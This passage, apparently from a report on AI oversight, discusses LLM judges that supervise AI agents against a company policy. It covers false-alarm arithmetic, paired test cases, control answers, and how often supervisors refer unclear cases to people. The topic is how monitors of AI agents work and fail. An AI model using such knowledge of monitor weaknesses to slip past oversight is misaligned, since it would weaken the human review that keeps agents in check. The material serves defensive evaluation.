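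Alloula and colleagues similarly separate judging into two steps. The judge first identifies a text's category and severity, then uses the policy to decide whether that combination is unsafe. Under their policy, the sentence "women have historically been discriminated against" belongs to the violence and hate category, but its severity is low, so it counts as safe. A definition of a new concept helps the judge identify the category, but not rate the severity or decide whether the combination is unsafe.

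Results from Kumar and colleagues fit this distinction. When they varied four kinds of input separately, the source material accounted for the whole improvement in finding errors. A statement of the requirements did most to reduce unfounded complaints, because it helped the judge ignore discrepancies that did not matter.

The company could add an instruction to flag anything harmful, but the supervisor would then have to judge harm largely from stored knowledge. Often that will be good enough, because a new method may lead to a familiar harm. A model has learned in training that hiding payments from auditors is wrong, even if the term "brall" is new to it. It still has to infer that a brall could hide a payment, since a lender that plans to move can disguise a gift as a loan. The definition doesn't suggest this use, so a useful document would explain why the company bans bralls and which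 cases are serious.

Legal work provides some evidence that knowing the rules is different from judging well. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), three models took the qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement appeal body. They scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90 percent. When another model graded their work, its grades differed substantially from the examiners'. The models are from 2025 or earlier and the exam tests existing law, but the rules in this field are public and the difficulty lies in weighing them.

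### What 90 percent accuracy means in practice

Violations are rare in most settings, and this makes a fairly accurate supervisor much less useful than it seems. Suppose the agents take 1,000 actions, of which 2 percent, or 20, break a rule. The supervisor gives the right verdict on 90 percent of violations and 90 percent of permitted actions:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 violations | 18 | 2 |
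| 980 permitted actions | 98 | 882 |

The supervisor catches 18 violations and misses 2, but it also raises 98 false alarms. In general, if a share s of actions are violations, the supervisor catches a share r of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of permitted actions, then

share of alarms that are real = rs / (rs + f(1 − s))

Here, 18 of the 116 alarms are correct, or about 16 percent. Because about five in six are groundless, a person who reviews them may soon stop reading them carefully. Overall accuracy is a poor guide, since a supervisor that never flagged anything would be right 98 percent of the time. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) accordingly includes a judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate separately when it estimates how well a system performs.

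Reducing false alarms helps most. If the supervisor still caught 90 percent of violations but wrongly flagged only 2 percent of permitted actions, it would raise about 20 false alarms, and nearly half of its alarms would be real.

A second supervisor could check the 116 alarms. If it were also 90 percent accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first supervisor's, it would confirm about 16 of the 18 real violations and 10 of the 98 false alarms. But two supervisors that work from the same document are likely to make the same mistakes, especially if the document has a gap.

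### Checks before relying on a supervisor

The company should first measure the supervisor's score without the document. If that is nearly as high as its score with the document, the test will not show how the supervisor would handle a rule that departs from its stored knowledge. Replacing the document with an unrelated one, as Alloula and colleagues did with their explanations, shows whether any extra text has the same effect.

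The test cases should not appear in the document, and they should come in pairs that differ in one relevant fact. Shah and colleagues paired each outdated citation with the same citation at a date when it was still correct. In a pilot, these pairs revealed that one model flagged almost every old citation regardless of the date. For bralls, a pair could be one loan where the lender moves before the borrower repays and one where she moves afterwards.

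Deliberately unsuitable answers also help test a judge. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, has its judges grade three controls for each case: the correct solution, the solution for a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A judge that gives a high mark to the solution for a different case is responding to legal style rather than content.

An evaluation needs to grade the supervisor's reasons as well as its verdicts. With both documents and no record, Claude Opus 4.5 raised some objection to 19 of 48 answers that cited the current standard, although it never claimed that the standard was out of date. If it had raised similar objections to the wrong answers, a count of flagged answers would have credited it with catching errors it had not identified. Reading the supervisor's written reasoning helps, but OpenAI warns that its safeguard models' reasoning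 can include invented content that does not match the policy they were given.

The company can test for conflicts with stored knowledge by reversing part of the rule and checking that the verdicts change in exactly the cases the reversal affects.

Every test set should include enough violations to estimate the supervisor's catch rate precisely. If it contains 20 and the supervisor catches 18, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 97 percent.

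Finally, the supervisor should refer a case to a person when the document does not settle it, such as a brall that the borrower has half repaid. It might not do so even when given the option. Shah and colleagues let judges report that the record conflicted with the documents or that they could not confirm whether a standard was current. On the 24 outdated citations missing from the record, Gemini used this option 14 times, Gemma 3 times, GPT-5.5 twice and Claude never. The company should test the supervisor on both cases that the document settles and cases that it leaves open, because unnecessary referrals give reviewers more work. A supervisor that referred 5 percent of 1,000 actions would add 50 cases to the 116 alarms that people already had to review.
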